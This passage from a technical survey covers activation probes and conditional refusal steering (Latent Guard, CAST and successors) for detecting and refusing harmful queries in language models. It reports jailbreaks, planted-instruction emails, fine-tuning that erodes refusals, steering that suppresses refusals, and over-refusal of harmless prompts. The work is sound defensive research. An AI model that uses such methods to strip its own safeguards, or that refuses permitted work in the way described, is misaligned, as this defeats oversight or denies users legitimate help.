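The two families of detector can give conflicting results for an unfamiliar query. Subtracting a query's squared Mahalanobis distance to the targeted average from its squared distance to the untargeted average cancels the squared terms in $x$ and leaves the linear discriminant. For (4, 1), the squared distances from the untargeted and targeted averages are 16.1 and 9, a difference of 7.1. For (1, 4), they are 2.8 and 1, a difference of 1.8. The discriminant therefore scores (4, 1) as more clearly targeted, although the distance detector rejected it for being too far from the targeted examples. A query at (40, 1) would score higher still, even if none of the detector's training examples resembled it.

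| Detector | Examples needed | Main weakness | Response to a very unfamiliar query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Both kinds | Ignores spread | Depends on its side of the boundary |
| Linear discriminant | Both kinds, in large numbers | Covariance is hard to estimate | Depends on its side of the boundary |
| Logistic regression | Both kinds | Can fit accidents in the data | Depends on its side of the boundary |
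| Mahalanobis distance | Targeted only | Assumes one cloud | No flag |
| Distance to nearest targeted examples | Targeted only | Needs examples of every variety | No flag |
| Vote of nearest neighbours | Both kinds | Needs examples of every variety | Copies the closest examples, however distant |

Like the box, a detector fitted only to targeted examples rarely blocks unrelated queries but misses targeted ones written in a new style. The operator can reverse this tradeoff by fitting the detector to permitted queries and flagging everything far from them. This approach suits a narrow service, such as a bank's assistant, better than a general chatbot.

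*AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for software built on language models, measures a query's distance from the safe average and from the unsafe average. If both distances exceed a threshold, it marks the query as unfamiliar. With a threshold of 2.5, a query at (1, 4) would count as familiar and one at (4, 1) as unfamiliar. The operator could send the unfamiliar query for a closer check.

### Which layer and which token

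Most researchers choose a layer by fitting a detector at every layer and keeping the one that does best on a separate set of queries. The best layer depends on the label. Choo and colleagues probed Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, for three properties of a query. Layer 7 was best for whether the query requires computation, layer 14 for whether it requires outside information, and layer 16 for whether it asks for a change in an outside system. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern for the truth of statements, which a linear classifier detects best in the middle layers of small models. Later layers either lose this information or hold it in a form that a linear classifier can't separate.

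The best layer also depends on the examples used to choose it. To train his probes for unsafe requests, Tsatsos divided the XSTest prompts into eight groups, left out one group at a time and chose the layer using the other seven. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23. Using one fixed layer instead barely changed the results, so in this case several layers were about equally good.

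The main alternative to reading the last token is to average over several. Kramár and colleagues define a probe that scores each token and takes the mean. When the score is a weighted sum of the activation's components, this is the same as scoring the average activation. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of each prompt. An average depends less on the final token, but a single telling word contributes only an eighth of the score in an eight-token average, and far less when the average covers all of a long prompt.

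Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that no layer or token position was best on every dataset. He trained probes to detect malicious prompts on a collection of datasets and tested each probe on a dataset held out from its training. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the probe was 43% accurate at the last token of the user's message and 65% accurate at the last formatting token after it. On a set of emails with planted instructions, it was 71% accurate at the user's last token and 29% accurate at the last formatting token.

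### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

The choice of token can determine which property a detector learns, since activations group by harmfulness at the end of the user's text and by refusal at the end of the formatting tokens. Zhao and colleagues computed a mean-difference direction at each position, and in Llama 2 the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.1. By comparison, the refusal direction had an average cosine of 0.57 with the activations of instructions that the model refused and −0.14 with those of instructions it accepted.

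The formatting tokens also affect whether the model refuses. When Zhao and colleagues deleted them from harmful prompts, the refusal rate fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Alibaba's Qwen2.

Two studies support separating harmfulness from refusal in other settings. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Its harmfulness direction separated harmful requests from their harmless counterparts by five standard deviations, compared with 1.05 for the discriminant in the two-number example. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examined attacks spread over several messages and called the two representations "partially distinct". In most settings, harmfulness directions separated the conversations better than refusal directions did.

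Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It calculates the cosine score from the previous formula at every layer, using the averages of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and flags the query if the mean score over all layers is positive. They tested it on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate language model trained to classify unsafe text. Latent Guard caught between 42% and 75% of the persuasion prompts that had fooled the three models they tested, while Llama Guard caught at most 18%. Latent Guard did worse in other cases, such as on Qwen2, where it caught 54% of the harmful requests placed inside a prepared template and Llama Guard caught 91%.

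Zhao and colleagues then retrained the models on up to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores hardly changed. They also found that refusal directions are much alike across categories of harm, while harmfulness directions differ, so a refusal detector would be a poor choice for catching a single category.

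### How to tell a skill from its surface

Anyone could separate most GSM8K questions from MBPP exercises by looking for the word "function", so the clusters that Li and colleagues found may reflect format, length or vocabulary. Researchers have several ways to check:

- Train a text-only classifier on the same queries, for example one that counts words. If it does as well as the probe, the benchmark gives no evidence that activations add anything.
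- Paraphrase the queries. A skill detector should give the same answer when only the wording changes, and a different answer when the wording stays and the skill changes.
- Put both classes in the same format, with similar lengths and subjects.
- Test on a dataset that contributed nothing to the training set. New questions from a familiar benchmark are a weaker test, because they share its style.
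- Translate the queries. A Hindi request for a sorting program has hardly any words in common with an English one.

Paraphrasing or translating a text can leave its topic unchanged, so a detector that passes paraphrase and translation tests may be detecting the topic rather than the skill. Matching the topics of the two classes addresses this problem more directly.

### Harmful requests under these controls

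Most of the evidence concerns harmful requests. Wang and colleagues trained probes on several pairs of harmful and harmless datasets, and the probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same pair. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often words and short phrases occur in each class, scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%. Because word and phrase frequencies usually separate these datasets about as well as the probes do, the results can't show whether the probes rely on wording.

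The results on unseen datasets were much worse. Wang and colleagues trained probes to separate ordinary instructions in Alpaca from harmful questions in one of two other collections. Across seven models, the probes caught between 0% and 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in another collection. A probable reason is that AdvBench is written as commands, like Alpaca, while the harmful training sets are mainly questions. A probe that learned to tell questions from commands would classify AdvBench's requests as harmless. Using a larger model or a different layer didn't solve the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on AdvBench was 23% at the first layer, 32% at a middle layer and 42% at the last.

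The paraphrase test supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rephrase their harmless rewrites without the sentence pattern of the harmful originals. For Llama-3.1-8B and AdvBench, the share of harmless prompts correctly passed rose from 21% to 96%, and it reached at least 83% in all six combinations of model and dataset tested. Trigger words also caused errors, with a false positive rate between 40% and 80% on the safe prompts in XSTest.

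However, the training data for these probes contained no harmless prompts with the pattern or vocabulary of harmful ones, so the probes could not learn from it to ignore either. Tsatsos included such hard negatives by training on XSTest itself, where the alarming words appear in both classes, and tested each probe on a type of wording left out of its training data. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73 and prompt length alone was no better than guessing. The probes scored highest in all eight test groups for all four models.

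The probes' lead over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a set of prompts from different authors. The probes had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier had 0.64. For Llama-3.1-8B the difference was only 0.03, within the margin of uncertainty. Hard negatives evidently help a probe rely less on the wording of its training prompts, but much of the benefit does not transfer to prompts built in another way.

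Latent Guard did better on XSTest than Wang and colleagues' probes, correctly passing 79% to 100% of the harmless prompts, depending on the model. But the two papers' false positive rates are not directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues tested only the prompts that each model had wrongly refused, and they combined all layers at the end of the user's text.

### Thresholds and dataset identity

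Fomin tested whether more varied training data would help. He collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, about half of them malicious. He trained a probe on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when they came from an unseen dataset. Across four models, this drop in AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

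This loss is much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found. One reason is probably that Fomin's probes trained on over a dozen datasets instead of two. Another is that accuracy depends on the threshold and AUROC does not. On a new dataset, a probe may still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones even if all its scores have shifted downwards. Tsatsos saw a large shift of this kind. When he set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, his probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. An operator can correct a shift by choosing a new threshold from a labeled sample of recent traffic, but changing the threshold can't fix a poor ranking.

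Fomin also trained a classifier to identify each prompt's dataset from the activations alone, and it was right 89% of the time. Many of his datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognizing the dataset was often enough to get the label right. Accuracy still fell by about 12.5 percentage points in datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, so the loss did not come only from the single-label datasets.

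To find out which parts of a probe relied on such shortcuts, he used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a few active features. For each feature $j$, he divided its weight after leaving out dataset $i$ by its original weight, and took the lowest result:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means the feature is useful whichever datasets are present, while a value near or below zero means it gets its weight from one dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight and removing the directions that identify datasets, but none closed the gap. He found that these directions partly overlap with those that signal an attack, so removing one probably damages the other.

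When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether the same prompts were safe, the models answered correctly for at least 96% of the prompts in each of four datasets. They concluded that the models can recognize harm but that the probes don't use this ability. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) builds on this idea by adding a short classification request after the user's text and reading the activations there. The resulting probe transferred better to new datasets. The paper does not claim that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data disappears, or that the probe reads true harmfulness, since the added request is itself an instruction pattern.

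### Skills under the same controls

Tests of skill are rarer, and their results are mixed. In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) tried to separate questions that call for knowledge from questions that call for reasoning. They used 16 subjects from the MMLU exam, all in the same four-option multiple-choice format. Eight subjects, such as anatomy and prehistory, represented knowledge, and eight, such as formal logic and college physics, represented reasoning. They tested the probes on questions from subjects left out of training.

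In five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, the probes scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where guessing scores about 0.5. But a classifier that saw only short sequences of letters from the questions scored just 0.017 to 0.070 lower. To test whether this lead was meaningful, the researchers repeated the procedure for all 12,870 ways of dividing 16 subjects into two groups of eight. In 18% to 44% of these divisions, depending on the model, the probes beat the text classifier by at least as much as before. The best layer also changed when the researchers switched to another set of tasks.

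They also tested an arbitrary division of subjects that corresponds to no skill. Probes appeared to detect this division when tested on new questions from the subjects they had trained on, but not when tested on new subjects. This shows how easily a detector can memorize subjects. Li and colleagues' test on new GSM8K questions has the same weakness. The negative result on reasoning is also limited, because physics questions also require knowledge, law questions also require inference, and the study could have missed a moderate effect.

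Choo and colleagues got a more positive result with narrower labels and closer matching. They labeled each query for three properties, which were whether it needed computation, whether it needed outside information and whether it needed a change to an outside system. These combine into eight classes. Part of their data came from 210 scenarios, each written in eight versions, one per class, so that a query's subject revealed little about its class. On 920 test queries, probes in four models got all three properties right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. The best of three text-only classifiers reached 86%.

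Another test used 220 queries written with misleading wording. One query describes a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables the report lists. The title makes the question look like it needs a search of live inventory, but the answer is already in the query. On these queries, the probes got all three properties right 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text-only classifiers. The queries were designed to mislead classifiers that count words, so those classifiers were bound to do worse. But the probes' accuracy also fell by more than 30 percentage points, so they must have relied partly on the same cues.

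The need for computation is the property closest to a skill. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe identified it in 67% of the misleading queries aimed at it. The best text-only classifier, a small model that turns each sentence into one list of numbers, scored 56%, and guessing would give 50%. The probe scored 97% on whether a query asks for a change to an outside system. However, the labels for that property depend on the verbs in the query rather than on what the user ultimately wants, so the high score is weaker evidence that the probe detects more than wording.

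Testing across languages could help show how much of the remaining signal is vocabulary. Wang and colleagues worked mainly with English data, and Choo and colleagues leave other languages as an open question. An operator could train a Python detector on English requests and test it on Hindi ones, with Hindi questions about the history of programming as hard negatives. Without those negatives, a detector that had learned only the topic would pass the test.

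## How can a detected topic make the same model refuse?

When Key Space Detection flags a query, it stops the model and prints a fixed message. An operator can instead alter the model's activations on a flagged query so that the model writes a refusal itself. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called CAST that does this with two vectors. Adding the *refusal vector* to a model's activations makes the model refuse, and the *condition vector* determines which queries receive it. In one model, CAST raised the refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. Later tests on other models and other harmless prompts gave much worse results, often because CAST steered queries it should have left alone.

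### Why the refusal vector needs a switch

*Activation steering* adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activation $h$ at one or more layers while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If the strength $\alpha$ is too low, little changes, and if it is too high, the output stops making sense. A refusal vector on its own makes a model refuse almost everything. Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, refused 98.0% of harmful prompts and 91.8% of harmless ones when the vector was added to every query. A small Qwen model declined to name two countries that use the euro.

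CAST multiplies the refusal vector by a switch:

$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big) \cdot \alpha v$$

Here $c$ is the condition vector, $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The function $f$ is 1 if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise.

CAST checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. In Hermes 2 Pro, which has 32 layers, it checks at layer 7 and adds the refusal vector at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24, so the result can steer the same forward pass. If the condition is met, CAST keeps adding the vector for every token of the reply.

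### Extracting the two vectors

Both vectors come from a *contrast set*, a collection of paired examples that differ in the property of interest. For the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues combined each of 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions with 100 pairs of typical reply openings, one refusing and one helpful, to make 10,000 pairs. In one pair, "Explain dark matter" is followed by "Sorry I can't" in one example and "Sure! Let me" in the other. They averaged the activations over only the tokens of the opening.

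For the harmfulness condition vector, each pair consists of a harmful and a harmless prompt with no reply, and activations are averaged over every token of the prompt. Lee and colleagues note that using the last token might work better for long prompts, because averages could reflect differences in length.

The remaining steps are the same for both vectors. At each layer, they subtract the average activation $\mu$ of all the examples from each example's activation, then take the *first principal component* of the result, which is the direction in which the centred activations vary most.

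This procedure ignores the labels, so it finds the intended property only if that property is the largest source of variation. In the two-number example used earlier to compare flat boundaries, the second number was much noisier than the first. The first principal component in that example is about (0.03, 1), almost entirely the noisy number. Its AUROC is 0.60, even lower than the plain mean difference's 0.67.

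A well-matched contrast set reduces the risk by keeping everything else constant. The refusal set does this by using the same instruction in both halves of each pair. In the harmfulness set, the two halves can also differ in topic. For example, one pair contains a request for insults to use on a mother-in-law and a question about robots in manufacturing.

### What the similarity measures

Suppose an activation is $h = (3, 4)$ and the condition vector is $c = (1, 0)$. The projection of $h$ onto $c$ is $(3, 0)$, so

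$$\mathrm{sim} = \frac{(3,4)\cdot(3,0)}{5 \times 3} = \frac{9}{15} = 0.6$$

Now take $h = (-3, 4)$, which points away from $c$. Its projection is $(-3, 0)$, and the similarity is again 0.6, although the cosine between $h$ and $c$ is −0.6. The same thing happens for any $h$ that has some component along $c$. Since $\mathrm{proj}_c h = \frac{h \cdot c}{c \cdot c}\,c$,

$$\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h) = \frac{(h \cdot c)^2 / \lVert c \rVert^2}{\lVert h \rVert \cdot |h \cdot c| / \lVert c \rVert} = \frac{|h \cdot c|}{\lVert h \rVert \lVert c \rVert} = |\cos(h, c)|$$

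The similarity is the absolute cosine, so the sign is lost.

In practice Lee and colleagues first apply $\tanh$ to each entry of the projection, squeezing it into the range from −1 to 1. They say this makes the behaviour more predictable. In the example it changes $(3, 0)$ to $(0.995, 0)$, and the similarity stays at 0.6. $h$ and $-h$ still get the same score, because reversing $h$ also reverses the projection and its $\tanh$.

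The missing sign doesn't matter if the cosines for harmful and harmless queries have the same sign and one group's are larger in magnitude. If the two groups have cosines of, say, 0.05 and −0.05, the basic formula cannot tell them apart. CAST subtracts the average activation when it extracts $c$ but not when it checks a new query, so the two groups' cosines are not guaranteed to have the same sign.

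Because the similarity is an absolute value, a "larger than $\theta$" rule flags queries aligned with $c$ in either direction, while a "smaller than $\theta$" rule flags queries nearly perpendicular to it. The harmfulness rule for Hermes 2 Pro flagged queries with a similarity below 0.048. The model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that space have an absolute cosine of about 0.012 on average. A query might therefore meet the condition just because it has little to do with $c$.

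### Choosing the layer, threshold and comparison

Lee and colleagues choose the layer, the threshold and the comparison ("larger" or "smaller") by *grid search*. They try many combinations on the training prompts and keep the one with the highest F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct flags}}{2 \times \text{correct flags} + \text{wrong flags} + \text{misses}}$$

They search only the first half of the layers. The best settings differ greatly between models, so each model needs its own search. For harmfulness, the rule was "above 0.558 at layer 2" in Zephyr and "below 0.04 at layer 8" in OLMo. They set by hand how strong the refusal vector is and which layers receive it. Most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat.

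The F1 score depends on how common targeted queries are, and half of the harmfulness training set was harmful. On a balanced set, for example, a strict threshold with a 20% false negative rate and a 1% false positive rate would have an F1 of 0.88, while a looser one with rates of 10% and 5% would have 0.92. If only 100 queries in 10,000 were harmful, the strict threshold would have an F1 of 0.57 and the looser one 0.26. An operator would do better to search for a threshold on data with a realistic share of targeted queries, or to set the false positive rate first.

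### The test on harmful prompts

For the main experiment, Lee and colleagues had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 in each of 45 categories from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. They paired each prompt with a random Alpaca instruction. They tested on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 500 other Alpaca instructions. Each table cell gives the refusal rate on the harmful prompts, then on the harmless Alpaca instructions.

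| Model | No steering | Refusal vector on every query | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | 45.8% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 96.4% | 90.7% / 2.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 (32B) | 80.7% / 3.0% | 84.4% / 80.6% | 86.7% / 3.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% / 5.2% | 93.3% / 89.6% | 86.2% / 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% / 1.0% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 83.3% / 2.4% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% / 0.2% | 99.3% / 94.8% | 88.2% / 6.8% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% / 0.6% | 77.1% / 46.0% | 69.8% / 1.8% |
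| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8% / 2.4% | 99.1% / 98.6% | 83.3% / 3.0% |

On the same prompts, Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse unsafe requests, refused 88.4% of the harmful ones and 3.0% of the harmless ones. CAST got NeuralDaredevil to refuse most harmful prompts, even though that model's developer had removed its refusal direction.

The refusal rate depends on how often the switch turns on and how well the refusal vector works once it does. The first can be roughly estimated from the table. If the switch turned on for a share $g$ of the harmful prompts in Hermes 2 Pro, the refusal rate should be about $98.0g + 19.3(1-g)$, and setting this equal to 83.3 gives $g = 0.81$. In six of the models the estimate lies between 76% and 83%. The same calculation for harmless prompts gives a false positive rate between 0.6% and 7%. The larger Qwen doesn't fit the formula, because CAST made it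 refuse more harmful prompts than steering every query did. In Danube, the refusal vector was the weaker part, since only 77.1% of harmful prompts were refused even when it was applied to every prompt.

Three features of the test probably make the results look better than they would be in practice. The language model wrote the training prompts as variations on SORRY-Bench prompts, so they closely resemble the test set. The harmless prompts include few or no hard negatives, so they are easy to recognize. Lee and colleagues also counted any reply as a refusal if it contained a word such as "harmful", "illegal" or "consequences", which could easily appear in a compliant answer to a harmful prompt. The word list also raises the refusal rates measured without steering, so the size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain.

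Adding training examples stopped helping CAST after a fairly small number. Lee and colleagues suggest that CAST relies on distinctions the model already represents, so its success depends more on the model and on well-chosen examples than on having many examples.

### Rules for separate topics

The same procedure works for narrower categories. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite Alpaca instructions to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice, while keeping sentence structure and length similar. "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" and "Write three actions for a heist". Each category had 700 training prompts and 500 test prompts. To extract a condition vector for one topic, they contrasted its prompts with the other four topics' prompts and the unmodified instructions.

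This comparison is better controlled than the one for harmfulness, because format and length reveal little about the category. The labels are still broad, though. A request to summarize copyright law counts as "legal opinion", and a request for a story about robbing a museum counts as "crime planning". For the legal, crime and health rules, the search selected layer 3 or 4 in both Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 Pro. Such early layers probably reflect vocabulary and general subject more than intent, so the crime rule would distinguish poorly between a request for help with a burglary and a request for a story about one.

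With these vectors, an operator can write rules such as "if the query is about hate speech or legal opinions, add the refusal vector". Each part of an OR rule has its own condition vector, layer and threshold, and the refusal vector is added if any part's condition is met. Llama 3.1 already refused many requests for hate speech and crime planning. Lee and colleagues added rules to refuse legal and health questions, and the model still answered ordinary ones.

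Every extra rule also wrongly flags more permitted queries. If five rules each flag 2% of permitted queries and their errors are independent, together they flag $1 - 0.98^5$, or 9.6%.

Subtracting the refusal vector instead of adding it suppresses refusals, so a rule can also make a model answer questions on a topic it normally declines. Lee and colleagues found that combining rules that add the vector with rules that subtract it tends to weaken the added refusals, because the two can conflict on the same query.

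### Refusing everything outside one domain

Reversing the comparison, from "larger" to "smaller" or vice versa, turns the switch on for exactly the queries that previously left it off. The operator of a health assistant can therefore use a single rule, "if the query is not about health, refuse", instead of listing every forbidden subject. Lee and colleagues tested such rules on four categories that were not used in the extraction: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. The models refused these too, because the rules apply to any query outside the permitted topic.

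The rule worked better when hate speech was the permitted topic than when legal opinions were. To explain the difference, Lee and colleagues used a separate sentence-embedding model to measure how far each topic's training prompts were in meaning from the test prompts in all other categories. The rule raised refusals in those categories more when the permitted topic was more distant from them. Hate speech is far in meaning from most other requests, but legal questions share people, events and vocabulary with questions about crime, money and privacy. A threshold loose enough to admit most legal questions will also admit some questions on those subjects. The correlation is based on only a handful of topics, but it fits the general difficulty with hard negatives.

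CAST also outperformed a written instruction to answer one topic and refuse the rest in most categories. The models tested were small and from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such an instruction more reliably.

### Newer models and nearby prompts

In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reran CAST on six newer models with the same five topics. The table shows the refusal rates for crime planning, again on harmful prompts first and then on harmless ones.

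| Model | No steering | Refusal vector on every query | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.2% / 1.2% | 84.6% / 25.0% | 81.8% / 1.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4% / 1.4% | 65.4% / 48.6% | 65.4% / 48.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.4% / 0.6% | 75.2% / 47.2% | 41.2% / 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.6% / 0.8% | 87.2% / 49.6% | 79.4% / 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.8% / 0.4% | 86.0% / 22.2% | 77.0% / 3.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.8% / 1.4% | 90.2% / 68.0% | 78.4% / 19.4% |

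In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, CAST worked about as Lee and colleagues described. In Llama 3.2 1B, its two rates match those for steering every query, so it was apparently steering all the time. In Llama 3.2 3B, it mostly didn't steer, and refusals for sexual content reached only 9.8%. With CAST, two Gemma models refused nearly a fifth of harmless prompts. Kasliwal and colleagues were testing CAST as a competitor to their own method, and a more careful search for thresholds might have improved some of these results. Still, an operator can't assume that the standard procedure will make CAST steer only the intended queries.

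*AlphaSteer* (2025), which also proposes a rival to CAST, reports a more extreme failure. With CAST switched on, accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, fell to 0% in every model tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, CAST triggered refusal when similarity was below a threshold, and most of the maths questions fell below it. A plausible explanation is that a "smaller than" rule can catch queries merely because they are unlike $c$. Random Alpaca instructions may also include too few maths problems for these errors to affect the search.

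An unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence of a low false positive rate, because a broad exam can miss wrongful refusals that occur only on prompts resembling the blocked ones. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested CAST and three other steering methods on prompts similar to harmful requests that the models had answered. For each request, they generated ten harmless prompts, five with the same structure and five that reused its alarming words. Steering could make the models refuse many of these harmless prompts while barely changing their MMLU scores.

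### Changing the switch or the steering

Any detector can act as the switch, including a trained probe or a sparse feature. K-CAST, which Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, replaces the condition vector with a vote among the nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. This keeps information that merging all the examples into a single vector would lose.

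Valentino and colleagues tested K-CAST on reasoning errors, not refusal. Language models tend to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion sounds plausible, such as "All students read; some readers are professors; therefore some students are professors". Steering in one direction improved accuracy on valid arguments and steering in the opposite direction improved it on invalid ones, so the switch had to choose a direction for each argument. Llama 3.2 3B judged 77.8% of arguments correctly without steering, 81.0% with CAST and 92.6% with K-CAST. Neither method changed Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy much (85.3% without steering, 85.9% with CAST and 85.3% with K-CAST). A nearest-neighbour switch can therefore be much better than a single vector, but whether it reduces false refusals is untested.

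GAPS leaves the switch alone and changes which numbers in the activation receive the steering vector. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, point out that CAST shifts every number once the switch is on, including those that carry no information about the topic. They apply two filters:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\,(m_{\text{sep}} \odot m_{\text{post}}) \odot v$$

Here $g(h)$ is the existing switch, and each entry of $m_{\text{sep}}$ and $m_{\text{post}}$ is 0 or 1. The first filter, $m_{\text{sep}}$, keeps an entry only if its values reliably separate the unwanted examples from the others, which with 700 examples of each kind means an AUROC below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. The second, $m_{\text{post}}$, compares two bell curves, much as Neuron Adjust does, and keeps an entry only if its current value is more likely under the curve for the unwanted behaviour.

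Fereidouni and colleagues measured how often a model wrote toxic text. For each method, they chose the steering strength that reduced toxicity most without harming general ability beyond a fixed limit. They also tried the filters with DSAS, which steers more strongly as a probe's score rises instead of switching steering on or off.

| Method | Toxic replies, Gemma 3 4B | Toxic replies, Qwen 3 1.7B |
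|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

Most of the gain came from the second filter. GAPS doesn't change the switch, so it can't prevent a wrong flag, but it may limit the damage by altering fewer numbers. Its benefit for refusal is also unknown. Avoiding toxic words might require only a small adjustment, whereas turning an answer into a refusal changes the whole reply.

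Other successors adjust the steering to each query. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), AdaSteer varies the strength using a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, and SafeSwitch uses a probe to turn on refusal only when needed. AlphaSteer learns a steering vector that depends on the query, with a constraint meant to reduce the vector to zero for harmless activations. Canesse and colleagues included AdaSteer and AlphaSteer among the four methods they tested, so neither is proven to prevent refusals of harmless neighbours.

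Kasliwal and colleagues build the refusal into the model's weights instead of using a switch. They train one copy of the model to refuse a topic and another to comply, limiting changes to less than 5% of the parameters, then add the difference between the two copies to the original weights. On crime planning, the edited Gemma 3 4B refused 90.8% of harmful prompts and 2.8% of harmless ones, much better than CAST. For health advice, one edited model refused only 14.2% of the prompts it was supposed to refuse. The edit adds no computation while the model runs, but changing a rule requires producing new weights, whereas CAST only requires changing a setting.

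### One refusal direction or several

CAST uses one refusal vector per layer, which assumes that a single direction is enough to produce a refusal. Earlier work found one direction that could both cause and remove refusals. But according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues later found that families of directions, arranged in cones, can control refusal.

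*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of CAST's developers, measured how many directions are needed to control refusal. The team extracted sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, then tested whether adding them caused refusals and whether removing them stopped refusals.

For refusals of harmful requests, a single direction worked nearly as well as five. Different extraction methods found different directions that worked about equally well, though not every method succeeded on Llama. For refusal in general, captured by contrasting refusing and helpful replies to harmless questions, even five directions did not give reliable control. Removing them from Llama did not stop refusals, and removing them from Qwen made its text less coherent.

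CAST's refusal vector resembles the second kind, because it comes from refusing and helpful openings attached to harmless instructions. The result is less of a problem for CAST than for rules that suppress refusals, because CAST mainly adds refusals, and a single vector did that well in most of the models that Lee and colleagues tested. The result also comes from only two small models, with 50 test queries in each setting.

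Choosing a different refusal direction probably won't make a model more selective. Joad and colleagues extracted separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. The choice mainly affected the style of the refusal. Selectivity therefore has to come from the switch, and an operator with a reliable switch could show a fixed message instead, which blocks every flagged query. Steering doesn't guarantee that every flagged query is blocked, as Danube's results show, but it lets the model respond to the particular request. *ALTSTEER* builds on this by steering the reply towards a constructive alternative as well as a refusal.

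## Can readable features block hazardous knowledge, and does blocking remove it?

CAST compares each query with a single direction, and an operator can't tell what that direction responds to by inspecting it. The features of a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), the kind of network Fomin used to look for shortcuts, are easier to read because people can label many of them, for example as "mentions of living rooms". Since 2024, researchers have used these features to stop models from answering questions about biological weapons and cyberattacks. The newer systems block most hazardous questions in their main tests and barely lower general exam scores. But blocking doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model without the block can still get the hazardous knowledge.

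### From an activation to a few features

An SAE is a small separate network that somebody trains on activations from one layer of a model. Given an activation $h$, it computes a list of feature activations $f$ and then rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i v_i$$

Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $v_i$, and the function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. Training minimizes

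$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of features that are not zero. The first term keeps the rebuilt activation close to the original, and the second keeps the list of active features short. Activations in Google's Gemma 2 2B hold about 2,300 numbers. One public SAE for this model has about 16,000 features, of which roughly 142 are active on a typical token.

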